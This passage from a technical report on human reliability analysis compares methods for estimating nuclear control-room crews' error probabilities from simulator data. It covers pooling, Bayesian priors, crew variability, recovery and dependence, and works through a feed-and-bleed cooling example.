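Analysts can get larger groups of trials by ignoring some of the factors. When Nelson and colleagues dropped workload, time pressure, communication and a group of miscellaneous factors, the 139 monitoring contexts shrank to 50, and the largest grew from 157 trials to 460. But workload and time pressure are among the factors most likely to change the HEP. Broad groups can also hide contexts with high failure rates. In one context for diagnosis and planning, crews failed 8 of 31 trials, compared with 39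 of 5,485 for diagnosis and planning as a whole. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018), in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, warn against drawing conclusions from rates that combine contexts, because the mix of contexts in training differs from the mix in real events.

Researchers have published three ways to choose which data to combine. Azarm, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database*, use statistical tests. They first identify critical conditions, which change the error rate so much that trials must share them to be pooled. When crews operate controls, these conditions include irreversible actions and non-standard situations. Crews failed 13 of 96 trials that combined these two conditions and 14 of 1,970 trials with no critical combination of conditions.

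The method then compares the remaining 31 factors. It starts with the trials that match the task most closely and adds looser matches as long as the results agree. In an example from Azarm and colleagues, crews failed 1 of 103 trials that matched on 28 factors and none of 141 that matched on 27. A significance test showed that both results could come from the same HEP. Azarm and colleagues also compared the HEP distributions before and after adding the looser matches. The distributions overlapped by 83 percent, just above the threshold of 81 percent, and the mean fell only from 0.0044 to 0.0034. They therefore pooled the data as 1 failure in 244 trials.

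The significance test is weak when errors are rare. If crews had failed 4 of the 141 looser matches, nearly three times the rate in the closer ones, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The comparison of means would probably have revealed it, so that check matters more than the significance test. Another problem is that Azarm and colleagues take their priors from the same database as the evidence, so some trials can be counted twice, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

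James Chang of the NRC, one of SACADA's developers, uses expert judgment to relax the context. Kim and colleagues explain that he starts from one firm rule, which is that an element with a factor at its worst level can't be pooled with one in which that factor is at a milder level. Trials with "multiple concurrent demands" therefore can't be pooled with those with a lighter workload. Trials with a normal workload and trials with ordinary concurrent demands may be pooled if the analyst judges that their HEPs are close enough. This uses knowledge about the work that no test can extract from one or two errors. But two analysts may group the trials differently, and an analyst who has already seen the error counts may be swayed by them.

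### Weighting the prior

Nelson and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on those that lead to it. In their network, the probability of each type of error depends on the contextual factors. If an analyst doesn't know the level of a factor, the network can average over the possible levels, weighted by how often each occurs, such as 60 percent of the time for a normal alarm board, 35 percent for a loaded one and 5 percent for an overloaded one.

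The network doesn't pool data from similar contexts. Each context has its own prior probability and a weight, called the prior experience, and the software updates them with the trials from that context alone:

posterior probability = (prior probability × prior experience + failures) / (prior experience + trials)

The prior experience, or weight, is the number of trials that the prior counts as. *A Method to use SACADA Data for Estimating Human Error Probabilities* (Fitch, Nelson and Grantom, 2018) gives an example with a prior probability of 0.5 and a weight of 1. After 1 failure in 29 trials, the estimated error probability is (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 29) = 0.05. The Jeffreys update gives the same mean because its prior adds half a failure and half a success, which is equivalent to one trial with an error probability of 0.5.

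For SACADA, Nelson and colleagues used a much smaller weight of 0.001, so that any data would overwhelm the prior. In their example, the prior probability was 0.0057 and crews failed 1 of 12 trials. The resulting estimate was 0.083, the same as dividing 1 by 12. The table compares this weight with two larger ones and also shows the result if crews had failed none of the 12 trials.

| Prior experience | No trials | 0 failures in 12 | 1 failure in 12 |
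|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0057 | 0.0000005 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0004 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.0057 | 0.0051 | 0.014 |

The tiny weight brings back the problem that the prior was supposed to solve. Twelve clean trials lower the HEP by a factor of 12,000, and a single failure raises it to 0.083. A weight of 100 gives more sensible results, provided that the analyst has grounds for treating the prior as equivalent to 100 trials. (Analysts can use the same weight to discount old data.)

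A better approach would combine pooling and weighting. An analyst could build the prior from trials in similar contexts, excluding trials from the context being estimated, and set the prior's weight according to how similar the contexts are. The estimate would then start at the prior and move towards the context's own data as they accumulate.

### Differences between crews

The formulas so far treat every opportunity as independent, like tosses of the same coin. But the same crew performs many tasks in a session, and Groth and colleagues report that only 12 crews on average performed each SACADA element. If a crew communicates badly, it may make several errors for the same reason. A thousand trials from 12 crews therefore contain less information than a thousand trials from a thousand crews.

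Podofillini and Dang (2018), in *Simulator data and HRA models*, demonstrate the effect with 20 invented sets of results, in each of which one crew repeated one task ten times. The HEP varied between sets, with a median of 0.05 and 90 percent of values between 0.01 and 0.25. There were 21 failures in the 200 trials, but nine of the sets had none and four had three each. Pooling all the trials and applying the Jeffreys update gives a 90 percent interval of about 0.07 to 0.15. This interval is reasonable for the average HEP, though still too narrow, but it excludes the HEPs of most of the sets.

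A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If each set contains *m* trials and the correlation between trials in the same set is ρ, then *n* trials are worth only

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent trials for estimating the average. With the spread that Podofillini and Dang used, ρ is about 0.14, so the 200 trials are worth about 90.

A hierarchical model estimates a distribution of human error probabilities (HEPs) instead of a single value, so it doesn't treat all crews as the same. In Greco and colleagues' model, each specific task has an HEP drawn from a distribution for tasks of that type in that context. Each crew's HEP varies around the task's value, and the crew's errors depend on its HEP. Both distributions are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the HEP follows a bell curve. If σₜ is the standard deviation between tasks on this logarithmic scale and σ꜀ is the standard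 deviation between crews, the total spread is √(σₜ² + σ꜀²). The model estimates this spread and the center of the distribution from the data.

Greco and colleagues tested the model on artificial data in which 90 percent of the true HEPs lay between 0.025 and 0.10. They compared it with a single beta update on the combined counts.

| Failures / trials | 90% interval, single HEP | 90% interval, hierarchical model |
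|---|---|---|
| 11 / 200 | 0.032 to 0.083 | 0.003 to 0.14 |
| 27 / 500 | 0.039 to 0.071 | 0.007 to 0.14 |
| 58 / 1,000 | 0.046 to 0.071 | 0.011 to 0.14 |

The interval for a single HEP keeps shrinking towards the average as data accumulate, even though crews and tasks differ as much as before. The hierarchical interval covers the real spread but is much too wide at 200 trials and still too wide at 1,000. Neither is accurate here, but the hierarchical interval is safer for predicting how a particular crew will do on a particular task. The hierarchical model also gave a wider interval on real data from HuREX. For tasks in which a supervisor orders an operator to move a control, its error factor (the square root of the ratio between the top and bottom of the interval) was 2.8 times as large as the single-HEP model's.

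An interval that is too narrow can also make an analyst give too little weight to local evidence. Greco and colleagues used each of the two results from 200 trials as a prior for one plant, where two of ten crews failed the task. The single-HEP estimate rose only from 0.055 to about 0.06. The hierarchical estimate rose from 0.052 to 0.093, because its prior allowed for this plant being worse than average.

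The drawback of the hierarchical model is that it needs a lot of data. For human error probabilities (HEPs) around 0.05, it needed about 300 trials to bring the error factor down to 5.5. For HEPs around 0.005, the error factor was still about 6 after 1,000 trials. For HEPs below 0.001, Greco and colleagues expect the model to need more than 10,000 trials. Informative priors reduce the number of trials needed, but a prior centered ten times too high or too low biases the result when there is little data.

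Part of the reason is that each crew in these tests attempted a task only once. If 5 crews in 100 fail, every crew may have an HEP of 0.05, or 90 crews may be almost perfect and 10 may fail half the time. Only repeated attempts can distinguish these cases. The model also assumes that a crew's weakness on one task doesn't carry over to others. This is doubtful in HuREX, where each crew performs hundreds of primitive tasks in a session. A model for such data should include a term for each crew that applies to all of that crew's tasks.

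Another solution is to group crews by how they work. Podofillini and Dang illustrate this by dividing 11 failures in 200 trials among three types of crew, with 3 failures in 100 trials, 4 in 60 and 4 in 40. Each type then has enough trials for its own estimate. In *Crew performance variability in human error probability quantification*, Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) developed a method that bases such groups on patterns of behavior in simulator sessions. Their 2023 paper, *A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment*, adds expert judgment to a two-stage Bayesian model to make up for scarce data.

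### Sampling error, crew variability and model uncertainty

Sampling error arises because analysts see only a limited number of opportunities for error, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. It is the main problem with the 12 diagnoses. The Jeffreys interval measures only sampling error, and does so correctly only if the trials are independent.

Crew variability is a real difference between crews, so more data improve the estimate of it but don't reduce it. An analyst who wants the risk averaged over all crews can often use the mean HEP, but not when an accident requires the same crew to fail two tasks. Suppose half of crews have an HEP of 0.02 on each task and the other half 0.18. The mean is 0.10, and squaring it gives a 0.01 chance of failing both. The correct figure is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or about 0.016, because the weaker crews are more likely to fail both tasks. Differences between plants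 and scenarios within the same category have a similar effect.

Model uncertainty comes from the analyst's choices, including which prior to use, how to pool contexts and how to divide the event into tasks. More sessions may reduce the influence of the prior, but they won't show which division into tasks is right. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing methods to see how much these choices matter. When researchers applied the three SACADA approaches to feed and bleed, the highest HEP was about three times the lowest.

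## Correcting for context and for errors that are caught

An HEP from pooled training data describes an average situation. To apply it to a particular accident, an analyst has to allow for conditions that make the error more or less likely, and for the chance that somebody catches the error in time. In the simplest form,

HEP = nominal HEP × factor multipliers × recovery failure probability

With a nominal HEP of 0.001, a single multiplier of 4 and a recovery failure probability of 0.5, the corrected HEP is 0.002.

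### Measuring the effect of a factor

KAERI's analysts estimated multipliers from the HuREX data by regression, which separates each factor's effect from those of the others. Kim and colleagues report an error probability of 0.00043 for primitive tasks in which operators gather information and have nothing else urgent to do. When operators also face an urgent task, such as working out the overall condition of the plant early in an emergency, the probability is about 4.5 times as high, at 0.0019.

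The regression found different factors for each kind of task.

| Kind of primitive task | Factors with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Urgent additional task |
| Interpreting the situation | None found |
| Planning and directing the response | Type of task, change of procedure, check for a negative plant state, urgent additional task |
| Carrying out actions | Type of task, more than one initiating event, cautions in the procedure, attention to the task, complexity of local controls, training of local operators |

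The "none found" for interpretation reflects a lack of data. Crews in the digital control room made one error in 213 interpretation tasks, which is too few for a regression to show which conditions make errors more likely. An analyst who applied the same nominal HEP in every situation would treat a confusing accident like a simple one.

Training also leaves out some conditions almost entirely, such as large earthquakes and fires in the control room. For these, Kim and colleagues suggest multiplying the HuREX result by factors from older methods. That may be the best option available, but a multiplier depends on the baseline it was designed for. HEART's maximum factor of 11 for time shortage applies to HEART's generic tasks and may be quite wrong for reading one indicator.

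### How IDHEAS-ECA combines factors

The NRC designed its own method to cover situations that simulators rarely include, such as work outside the control room after a disaster. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* came out in October 2022 and replaced a version from 2020. The analyst first identifies the critical tasks, those that the crew must complete to avoid the human failure event. For each one, the analyst decides which of five "macrocognitive functions" it requires:

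- detection, or noticing cues and gathering information
- understanding, or making sense of that information
- decisionmaking
- action execution
- interteam coordination, such as between the control room and workers elsewhere in the plant

Each required function has its own failure probability, which depends on 20 performance influencing factors. Three of them set the base probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The analyst looks up a probability for each and combines them:

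*P*(base) = 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)

For understanding, familiarity contributes 0.01 if crews have trained on the scenario but rarely perform it, 0.1 if it is unfamiliar, and 0.3 for an extreme event like the Fukushima accident. If all three factors are favorable, the base probability is 0.0001 for detection and action execution and 0.001 for the other functions.

The other 17 factors have weights. A weight of 2 means that the factor on its own doubles the failure probability. When several apply, the analyst adds their effects:

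*P* = *P*(base) × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] / *R*

Here *R* is a recovery factor, which stays at 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value. Suppose an operator has to detect a signal in a rarely performed scenario (0.001), and the detection is moderately complex (another 0.001), so the base probability is about 0.002. If the operator is also under time pressure (weight 2) and the indicator is hard to pick out (weight 3), the probability becomes 0.002 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.008.

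The analyst then combines the probabilities for all the functions and tasks, and adds the chance that the crew makes no mistake but runs out of time. That chance can be very sensitive to assumptions. In one example from the NRC, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 percent within 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times follow lognormal distributions, the chance of running out of time is 0.0029. If the time available follows a Weibull distribution, another standard choice, the chance is 0.025, and if it is exactly 30 minutes, the chance is 0.00013. The highest result is nearly 200 times the lowest because the results depend on the extremes of the distributions, where there are hardly any data.

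The base probabilities and weights come mainly from IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of human error rates from many sources. The staff used the data available in July 2019. They trusted operating data from nuclear plants most and laboratory experiments with students least, and they filled gaps by interpolation and engineering judgment. The NRC later commissioned the study by Park and colleagues to get data from digital control rooms.

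Some of the weights are placeholders. If studies showed that a condition harms performance but didn't measure the harm, the staff assigned a weight of 1.1. If studies measured the harm, but not in a form that converts to error rates, they assigned 1.2. All six staffing conditions have a weight of 1.1 for every function, including the one for a key decisionmaker who lacks the knowledge to make the decision. Taken literally, that weight means an unqualified decisionmaker would raise the failure probability by only 10 percent. An analyst should treat a weight of 1.1 as a harm of unknown size and test how much the result changes with a larger weight.

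### When factors overlap

EMBRACE, KAERI's method for calculating HEPs from HuREX data, multiplies the weights of factors together, as HEART does. IDHEAS-ECA starts from 1 and adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1. The combined effect of two factors with weights of 2 and 3 is 6 by multiplication and 4 by addition, and for five factors with a weight of 3 each, it is 243 and 11. The NRC acknowledges that addition does not always give a good estimate and lists interactions between factors as future work.

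Either rule can fail if the effect of one factor depends on another. Park and colleagues compared automatic and manual control on Rancor, a simplified simulator from Idaho National Laboratory. They report that students' HEP was 4.1 times as high on tasks that used the automatic functions as on manual tasks, apparently because many students stopped watching the reactor's temperature while the automation raised the power. For licensed operators the ratio was 1.7, which was not statistically significant. There are too few data to prove that the two groups differ, but an analyst would not want to apply the students' multiplier to licensed operators.

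Factors that usually occur together cause another problem. In the invented data below, time pressure makes errors four times as likely and a heavy workload has no effect, but the two usually coincide.

| Conditions | Opportunities | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure and heavy workload | 4,500 | 36 |
| Time pressure only | 500 | 4 |
| Heavy workload only | 500 | 1 |
| Neither | 4,500 | 9 |

Someone who looked only at workload would find 37 errors in 5,000 tasks with a heavy workload and 13 in 5,000 without, and conclude that a heavy workload makes errors 2.8 times as likely. Multiplying the base HEP of 0.002 by 4 for time pressure and by 2.8 for workload gives about 0.023, when the true value is 0.008. A regression on both factors can avoid this mistake, but it must rely on the 1,000 tasks in which only one factor was present, and those contain only five errors.

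Analysts can also count one difficulty twice under two names. The NRC gives the example of a procedure that requires operators to choose between several strategies. An analyst could record this as a complex decision, with a base probability of 0.012, and also as a procedure that requires judgment, with a weight of 1.6. Using both raises the estimated error probability to 0.019. The NRC advises assessing the three base factors first and then leaving out anything they already cover.

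That advice does not settle every case. The staffing table gives the lack of a peer check a weight of 1.1, but the work processes table gives missing or ineffective peer-checking a weight of 10 for detection and action execution. Two careful analysts could get HEPs for the same control room that differ by a factor of about nine, depending on which table they use.

In extreme conditions, the formula can also give a result above 1, which isn't a valid probability. For example, multiplying a base probability of 0.3 for understanding by the weight of 17 for a procedure that doesn't match the situation gives 5.1. The analyst can then conclude only that failure is very likely.

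### Errors that crews catch

EMBRACE (Empirical data-Based crew Reliability Assessment and Cognitive Error analysis) estimates recovery separately. The analyst adjusts the error probability of each critical primitive task for context, then multiplies it by the chance that neither the operator nor a colleague catches the error. The analyst adds up the results for all the tasks and multiplies the total by the chance that later safeguards also fail. Kim and colleagues list seven sources of recovery.

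| Source of recovery | Recovery failure probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the operator or a colleague | 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the task | Measured in HuREX |
| A later step that re-evaluates the diagnosis | 0.5 | Assumed |
| An obvious cue, such as the lights going out | Same as the event's total error probability | Assumed |
| Shift change, for actions longer than 8 hours | 0.05 | Assumed |
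| Recheck once the plant is stable | 0.14 | Assumed |
| Monitoring by the shift technical advisor | 0.14 to 0.5 | Assumed |
| A separate procedure step that checks the result | 0.5 | Assumed |

A single assumed value can therefore halve the final HEP, or cut it by a factor of 20, even if no observed recoveries support that value.

Park and colleagues give measured counts from analog and digital control rooms and treat each error as one opportunity for recovery.

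| Kind of task | Analog: errors | Analog: corrected | Analog: recovery failure | Digital: errors | Digital: corrected | Digital: recovery failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 17 | 6 | 65% | 27 | 15 | 44% |
| Interpreting the situation | 8 | 2 | 75% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Planning and directing | 83 | 23 | 72% | 146 | 40 | 73% |
| Carrying out actions | 20 | 9 | 55% | 77 | 10 | 87% |

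Crews in digital control rooms corrected more of their errors in gathering information but far fewer of their errors in carrying out actions. The counts are small. If crews in both types of room were equally likely to correct information-gathering errors, the probability of a gap this large would still be about 23 percent. For errors in carrying out actions, that probability is about 0.3 percent, so the difference is probably real, though the calculation assumes that errors are independent. The 100 percent correction rate for interpretation errors is based on one error, so it is not a useful estimate.

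Park and colleagues suggest that large shared displays and personal workstations make information easier to reach, so operators notice more of their misreadings. To explain why operators catch fewer of their errors in actions, they point to the extra work of finding and arranging the right screens, but that better explains why operators might make more errors. Xing and Chang offer a more direct reason in *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*. An operator who uses a control on a screen can't feel or see a physical switch move, and colleagues find it harder to check what the operator did. The control rooms also belonged to different types of reactor, so the screens may not account for the whole difference.

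Accounting for recovery lowers an initial HEP of 0.01 to 0.0055 with the analog recovery failure figure, but only to 0.0087 with the digital one. Both recovery failure figures may be somewhat too high because the recorded sessions are short.

Park and colleagues studied licensed operators working alone on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a simplified simulator, to see how much coworkers contribute to correcting errors. These operators failed to correct 11 of 12 errors in gathering information and 8 of 9 in carrying out actions. Students on the same simulator corrected none of their 82 errors. All three corrections by the licensed operators came when the procedure later sent them back to the same task or to a related system, so the layout of the procedure may matter as much as the operator's alertness.

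Park and colleagues propose that the overall recovery failure probability is roughly the chance that the operator misses the error multiplied by the chance that the operator's colleagues also miss it. If so, colleagues in the digital control room missed about half of the information errors that operators had missed (0.44/0.92), and nearly all of the action errors (0.87/0.89). These figures are rough because they come from comparing two different simulators and rest on very few errors.

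The Korean results still cast doubt on some older values. The Cause-Based Decision Tree method multiplies a human error probability by 0.1 for self-review and by 0.5 for review by an extra crew member. Applying both assumes that only 5 percent of errors go uncorrected, but the Korean crews left 44 to 87 percent uncorrected in every category with more than one error. Park and colleagues consider the multiplication reasonable but think the values may need to change.

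IDHEAS-ECA gives no standard values for recovery. The analyst may raise *R* above 1 only if the crew can still go back and do the task correctly, has a cue that something went wrong, has somebody responsible for watching for it, and has enough time. In a related NRC method, experts judged that *R* should be between 2 and 20, which corresponds to recovery failure probabilities between 0.5 and 0.05.

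The NRC also warns against crediting ordinary checking in *R*, because its base probabilities already come from people who checked their own work or had colleagues check it. HuREX, however, counts errors that the crew later corrected. An analyst who multiplied an IDHEAS-ECA probability by the HuREX recovery figures would count the same checks twice.

### Dependence between errors

To estimate the chance that an error occurs and goes uncaught, analysts can multiply the chance of the error by the chance that a colleague misses it, but only if the second probability already allows for what caused the error. If a faulty display misled the operator, it will probably mislead a colleague who checks the same display. The colleague may also have heard the operator's explanation and be looking for evidence that it is right. An AI adviser can also mislead both people if they both rely on it.

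An analyst using THERP picks one of five levels of dependence. In this table, *p* is the probability of the second failure on its own.

| Dependence | Probability of the second failure, given the first | If *p* = 0.01 | If *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
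| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When *p* is very small, the three middle levels give about 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5. EMBRACE assumes these values for most sources of recovery. A new shift gets 0.05 because its members did not take part in the original mistake, while a procedure step carried out by the same crew gets 0.5. The ordering is sensible, but the numbers come from the rule, not from counts of errors that new shifts or later steps caught.

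Dependence also links separate human failure events in the same accident. If a crew has an HEP of 0.01 for each of two actions, the chance of failing both is 0.0001 if the failures are independent. With high dependence it is 0.01 × 0.505, or about 0.005, roughly 50 times as high. A crew may fail both actions because it misdiagnosed the accident. A slow crew may spend so long on the first action that it has too little time for the second, even if the actions have nothing else in common.

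The NRC's guidance on this kind of dependence is *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, by Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021). It extends IDHEAS-ECA to cover how one human failure event affects the next. In November 2025 the NRC asked for public comments on the guidance in a notice titled *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

The Electric Power Research Institute released its own method in 2025, after four years of work. Gunter and Thornsbury explain in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* that the method aims to identify realistic causes that could make a crew fail several actions. If the same mechanism would defeat every action in a group, the analyst can assign the group the lowest cognitive failure probability among its actions. This assumes complete dependence, since several failures can't occur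 together more often than the rarest of them occurs. If no single mechanism would defeat all the actions, the analyst has to estimate an HEP for the combination.

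## A worked estimate: feed-and-bleed cooling

Kim and colleagues present four HEPs for the feed-and-bleed example, three calculated from SACADA simulator data and one from HuREX simulator data. They range from 0.019 to 0.061. If a plant loses its feedwater once in 1,000 years, as in the invented event tree, the crew's failures would lead to core damage about once in 53,000 years at the lowest HEP and once in 16,000 years at the highest.

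### The accident

When a plant's main feedwater pumps stop, the reactor shuts down and auxiliary pumps take over. In this accident the auxiliary pumps fail too. The steam generators boil dry, and the reactor's own water heats up and its pressure rises.

This happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on June 9, 1985. According to the NRC's *Issue 125*, both steam generators dried out and the reactor's pressure rose. A relief valve opened and closed twice, then opened a third time and did not close promptly. In *Issue 122*, the NRC asked whether the procedures, training and instruments were good enough for deciding when to start feed and bleed.

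The SACADA data come from a Westinghouse plant with four steam generators and a conventional control room. After the shutdown, the crew works through the general emergency procedures while the shift technical advisor watches a computer display of the plant's critical safety functions. The heat-removal branch turns red when the narrow-range gauges read 14 percent or less in every steam generator and the auxiliary feedwater flow is below 576 gallons per minute. The advisor tells the supervisor, who switches to the procedure for a lost heat sink.

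Under that procedure, the crew first tries to restore feedwater from the auxiliary, main or condensate pumps. If all of these fail, the crew stops the reactor coolant pumps, starts emergency water injection and opens the relief valves.

### Three estimates from SACADA data

All three analyses break the event into training objective elements, describe the context of each, and look for matching trials in the database. They then combine the HEPs of the elements:

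HEP of the event = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The product is the chance that the crew gets every element right, so the formula treats a failure in any one element as a failure of the whole event.

Only three training scenarios in the data included feed and bleed. All began with a leaking steam generator tube, and one also included a steam leak, an electrical fault and a turbine control failure. Nelson and colleagues report that 12 to 15 crews typically ran each scenario, which would make about 40 attempts at feed and bleed. The analysts therefore relied on trials of other tasks in similar contexts, using the pooling methods described earlier.

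James Chang's analysis is the easiest to check. It has three elements, and Chang divided failures by trials for each.

| Element | Failures / trials | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the red branch and tell the supervisor | 2 / 155 | 0.0129 |
| Decide to enter the procedure, give up on feedwater and order feed and bleed | 4 / 1,169 | 0.0034 |
| Stop the coolant pumps, start the injection and open the valves | 1 / 420 | 0.0024 |

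The combined HEP is 1 − 0.9871 × 0.9966 × 0.9976 ≈ 0.019. This estimate is based on seven failures. One more crew failing the first element would have raised it to 0.025, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.012.

Chang grouped all the decisions into one element because they depend strongly on each other and the crew has many chances to correct a wrong one. Giving each decision its own HEP would have counted largely the same mistake several times.

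Nelson and colleagues used the same three elements but accepted only trials whose context matched exactly. Their HEPs were 0.0033 for noticing, 0.053 for deciding and 0.0050 for acting, which combine to 0.061. The HEP for acting is the sum of 0.0011 for stopping the coolant pumps and 0.0039 for starting feed and bleed. An earlier version in slides by Fitch and colleagues left out stopping the pumps and came to 0.060.

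The decision accounts for most of the total. Because the prior had almost no weight, 0.053 should be close to the failure rate observed in that exact context. Nelson and colleagues don't give the counts, but one failure in 19 trials would give this value.

It is also unclear which context the value describes, because two accounts give the same HEPs for deciding and noticing but describe the context differently. Kim and colleagues list the decision as based on a procedure, whereas the slides by Fitch and colleagues list it as based on knowledge. The cue the crew must notice is a "distinctive change" in one account and a "slight change" in the other.

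The counts are also inconsistent. Chang's 155 trials for noticing should include every exact match. One failure in 155 or fewer trials gives an HEP of at least 0.0065, and no failures would give almost zero with this prior, so neither case could produce 0.0033. The two analyses probably didn't match the same context in the same set of trials. Chang's version of the database was also smaller.

Azarm and colleagues followed the crew from the moment the reactor shut down and identified 11 critical tasks.

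| Task | HEP |
|---|---|
| Check that the reactor has shut down | 0.0029 |
| Check that the turbine has shut down | 0.0029 |
| Check that electrical power is available | 0.0024 |
| Check the status of the emergency injection | 0.0032 |
| Check whether injection is required and start monitoring the safety functions | 0.0054 |
| Determine the status of heat removal | 0.0014 |
| Switch to the procedure for a lost heat sink | 0.0032 |
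| Start the emergency injection | 0.0071 |
| Verify the path for the injected water | 0.0020 |
| Open the relief valves | 0.0080 |
| Verify that the relief path is adequate | 0.0020 |

The formula gives 0.0398 for these rounded values, and Azarm and colleagues report about 0.039. When they matched only the critical factors instead of the full context, they got about 0.030. The HEPs for the checks of electrical power and injection status come almost entirely from the priors, because crews had no failures in 23 matching trials of each check.

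The two verification tasks don't belong in this formula. If the valves are open and the crew forgets to verify them, the reactor is still cooled. In workshop slides, Azarm, Kim and colleagues (2018) themselves explain that verification could prompt the crew to correct a badly aligned path. Verification is therefore a form of recovery, and should lower the HEP for opening the valves instead of adding to the total. They also class stopping the coolant pumps as non-critical, though it is critical in the other two analyses.

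### The estimate from HuREX data

The Korean estimate is for an APR-1400 with a digital control room. The crew begins with a diagnostic flowchart. At step 5, they go to the procedure for loss of all feedwater if the water level in the steam generators is low. At step 10 of that procedure, they go to the feed-and-bleed procedure if the level falls below 1 percent. There, they arrange power for the safety valves, which serve as relief valves here, in step 7 and open the valves in step 9.

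These four critical steps contain 20 critical primitive tasks. Kim and colleagues left out instructions that don't affect whether the core is cooled, such as evacuating workers from the containment building. They published the individual probabilities only for step 7, in which somebody outside the control room has to switch on the power at a cabinet.

| Primitive task in step 7 | HEP |
|---|---|
| Move to this step of the procedure | 0.000676 |
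| Direct an operator to contact someone outside the control room | 0.000676 |
| Communicate with the person outside | 0.0121 |
| Switch on the power at the cabinet | 0.00447 |

The values already include the effects of context. For example, Kim and colleagues assumed the operators were attentive, the local controls were simple and the local operator was well trained. The four probabilities add up to 0.0179, and two thirds of this comes from the communication.

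The total for all 20 tasks is 0.0779, assuming that operators and their colleagues can catch some errors by reviewing their work. (Kim and colleagues add the probabilities. The formula used for SACADA would give about 0.075, so adding makes little difference.)

Step 7 accounts for at most 23 percent of the total. Four of the other 16 tasks involve gathering information, and each has an HEP of at most about 0.0019. Most of the total must therefore come from directing the response, including moving between procedures, and from opening the valves. Readers can't check this part of the estimate without the unpublished values.

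Kim and colleagues then consider other ways to recover from an error. The crew has 40 minutes after the shutdown, but the water level takes 20 minutes to fall far enough, which leaves only 20 minutes to act. They judged this too short for a new shift, a full recheck or the shift technical advisor to help. Step 10 of the feed-and-bleed procedure does tell the crew to check the results, so they applied the assumed recovery failure probability of 0.5:

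0.0779 × 0.5 = 0.039

This factor probably should not apply to the whole total. A crew that takes a wrong branch in the diagnostic flowchart may never open the feed-and-bleed procedure, and so never reach its step 10. If the check can catch only errors made after the crew enters that procedure, the HEP is between 0.039 and 0.078.

### Why the estimates differ

Kim and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in plants, contexts and required actions. But the highest and lowest estimates, which differ by a factor of 3.2, both come from SACADA data and concern the same plant design. Recalculating the estimates with one change at a time shows which choices affect them most.

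| Change | Original HEP | New HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first four checks from the 11-task estimate | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Use Chang's HEP for deciding in the exact-match estimate | 0.061 | 0.012 |
| Remove the local power supply from the Korean estimate | 0.039 | 0.030 or slightly more |
| Give no credit for the final check in the Korean estimate | 0.039 | 0.078 |

The first change concerns the scope of the event. The four checks follow any reactor shutdown, and the other analyses leave them out. The number of units also depends largely on scope, but more units don't always give a higher HEP. The estimate with 11 tasks is lower than one of the estimates with three, because the overall HEP also depends on the HEP of each unit.

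Context matching has the largest effect. If the highest estimate used Chang's value for deciding, it would become the lowest. Analysts can also describe the same action differently. Azarm and colleagues coded opening the relief valves as a simple, immediately recoverable action with a normal workload and plenty of time. Chang's basic context for the action element is a sequence of steps that takes significant effort to reverse, with competing demands and normal time.

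The third change reflects a difference between the plants, since crews at the Westinghouse plant can do everything from the control room. They also recognize the need for feed and bleed from the safety-function display, whereas the Korean crew recognizes it by following the flowchart and the procedure for loss of all feedwater.

None of the four calculations has a separate term for crews that respond correctly but run out of time. In *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, Hunter, Pan and colleagues used IDHEAS-ECA to estimate the chance of running out of time for the same action. Plants' own risk assessments put the time required at 2 to 8 minutes and the time available at 14 to 34 minutes. Hunter and colleagues assumed that a typical crew needs 5 minutes and has 20. If 90 percent of crews take between one third and three times the typical time,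 the chance of running out is 0.02, as large as Chang's whole estimate. If 90 percent take between half and twice the typical time, the chance is 0.0005.

The accident scenario can matter more than any of these choices. The NRC's standard risk models use a single HEP of 0.02 for feed and bleed at every pressurized-water reactor, in nearly all scenarios. Hunter and colleagues calculated about 0.004 for a loss of outside power, in which the crew has no prospect of restoring the main feedwater or condensate pumps. They got 0.04, about ten times as high, for cases where the crew might wait in the hope that the condensate pumps would refill the steam generators.

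The two results of 0.039 agree so closely partly by luck. One result includes routine checks that the other omits, and the second includes work outside the control room that the first plant doesn't require. Without these tasks, the results would be about 0.029 and 0.030, which are still close. But the Korean result would match much less well if the assumed recovery factor were 0.14 or 1 instead of 0.5. The agreement is some evidence for an HEP of a few percent, but not for 0.039 in particular.

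The estimates also differ on where crews are most likely to fail. In Chang's analysis, failing to notice the red branch contributes about 70 percent of the total. In the exact-match analysis, the decision contributes more than 85 percent. In the 11-task analysis, the largest HEPs are for opening the valves and starting the injection. Someone deciding what crews should practice to reduce the risk would therefore choose different tasks depending on which analysis they used.

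### A checklist for reviewers

Someone reviewing an estimate like these can work through the following checks.

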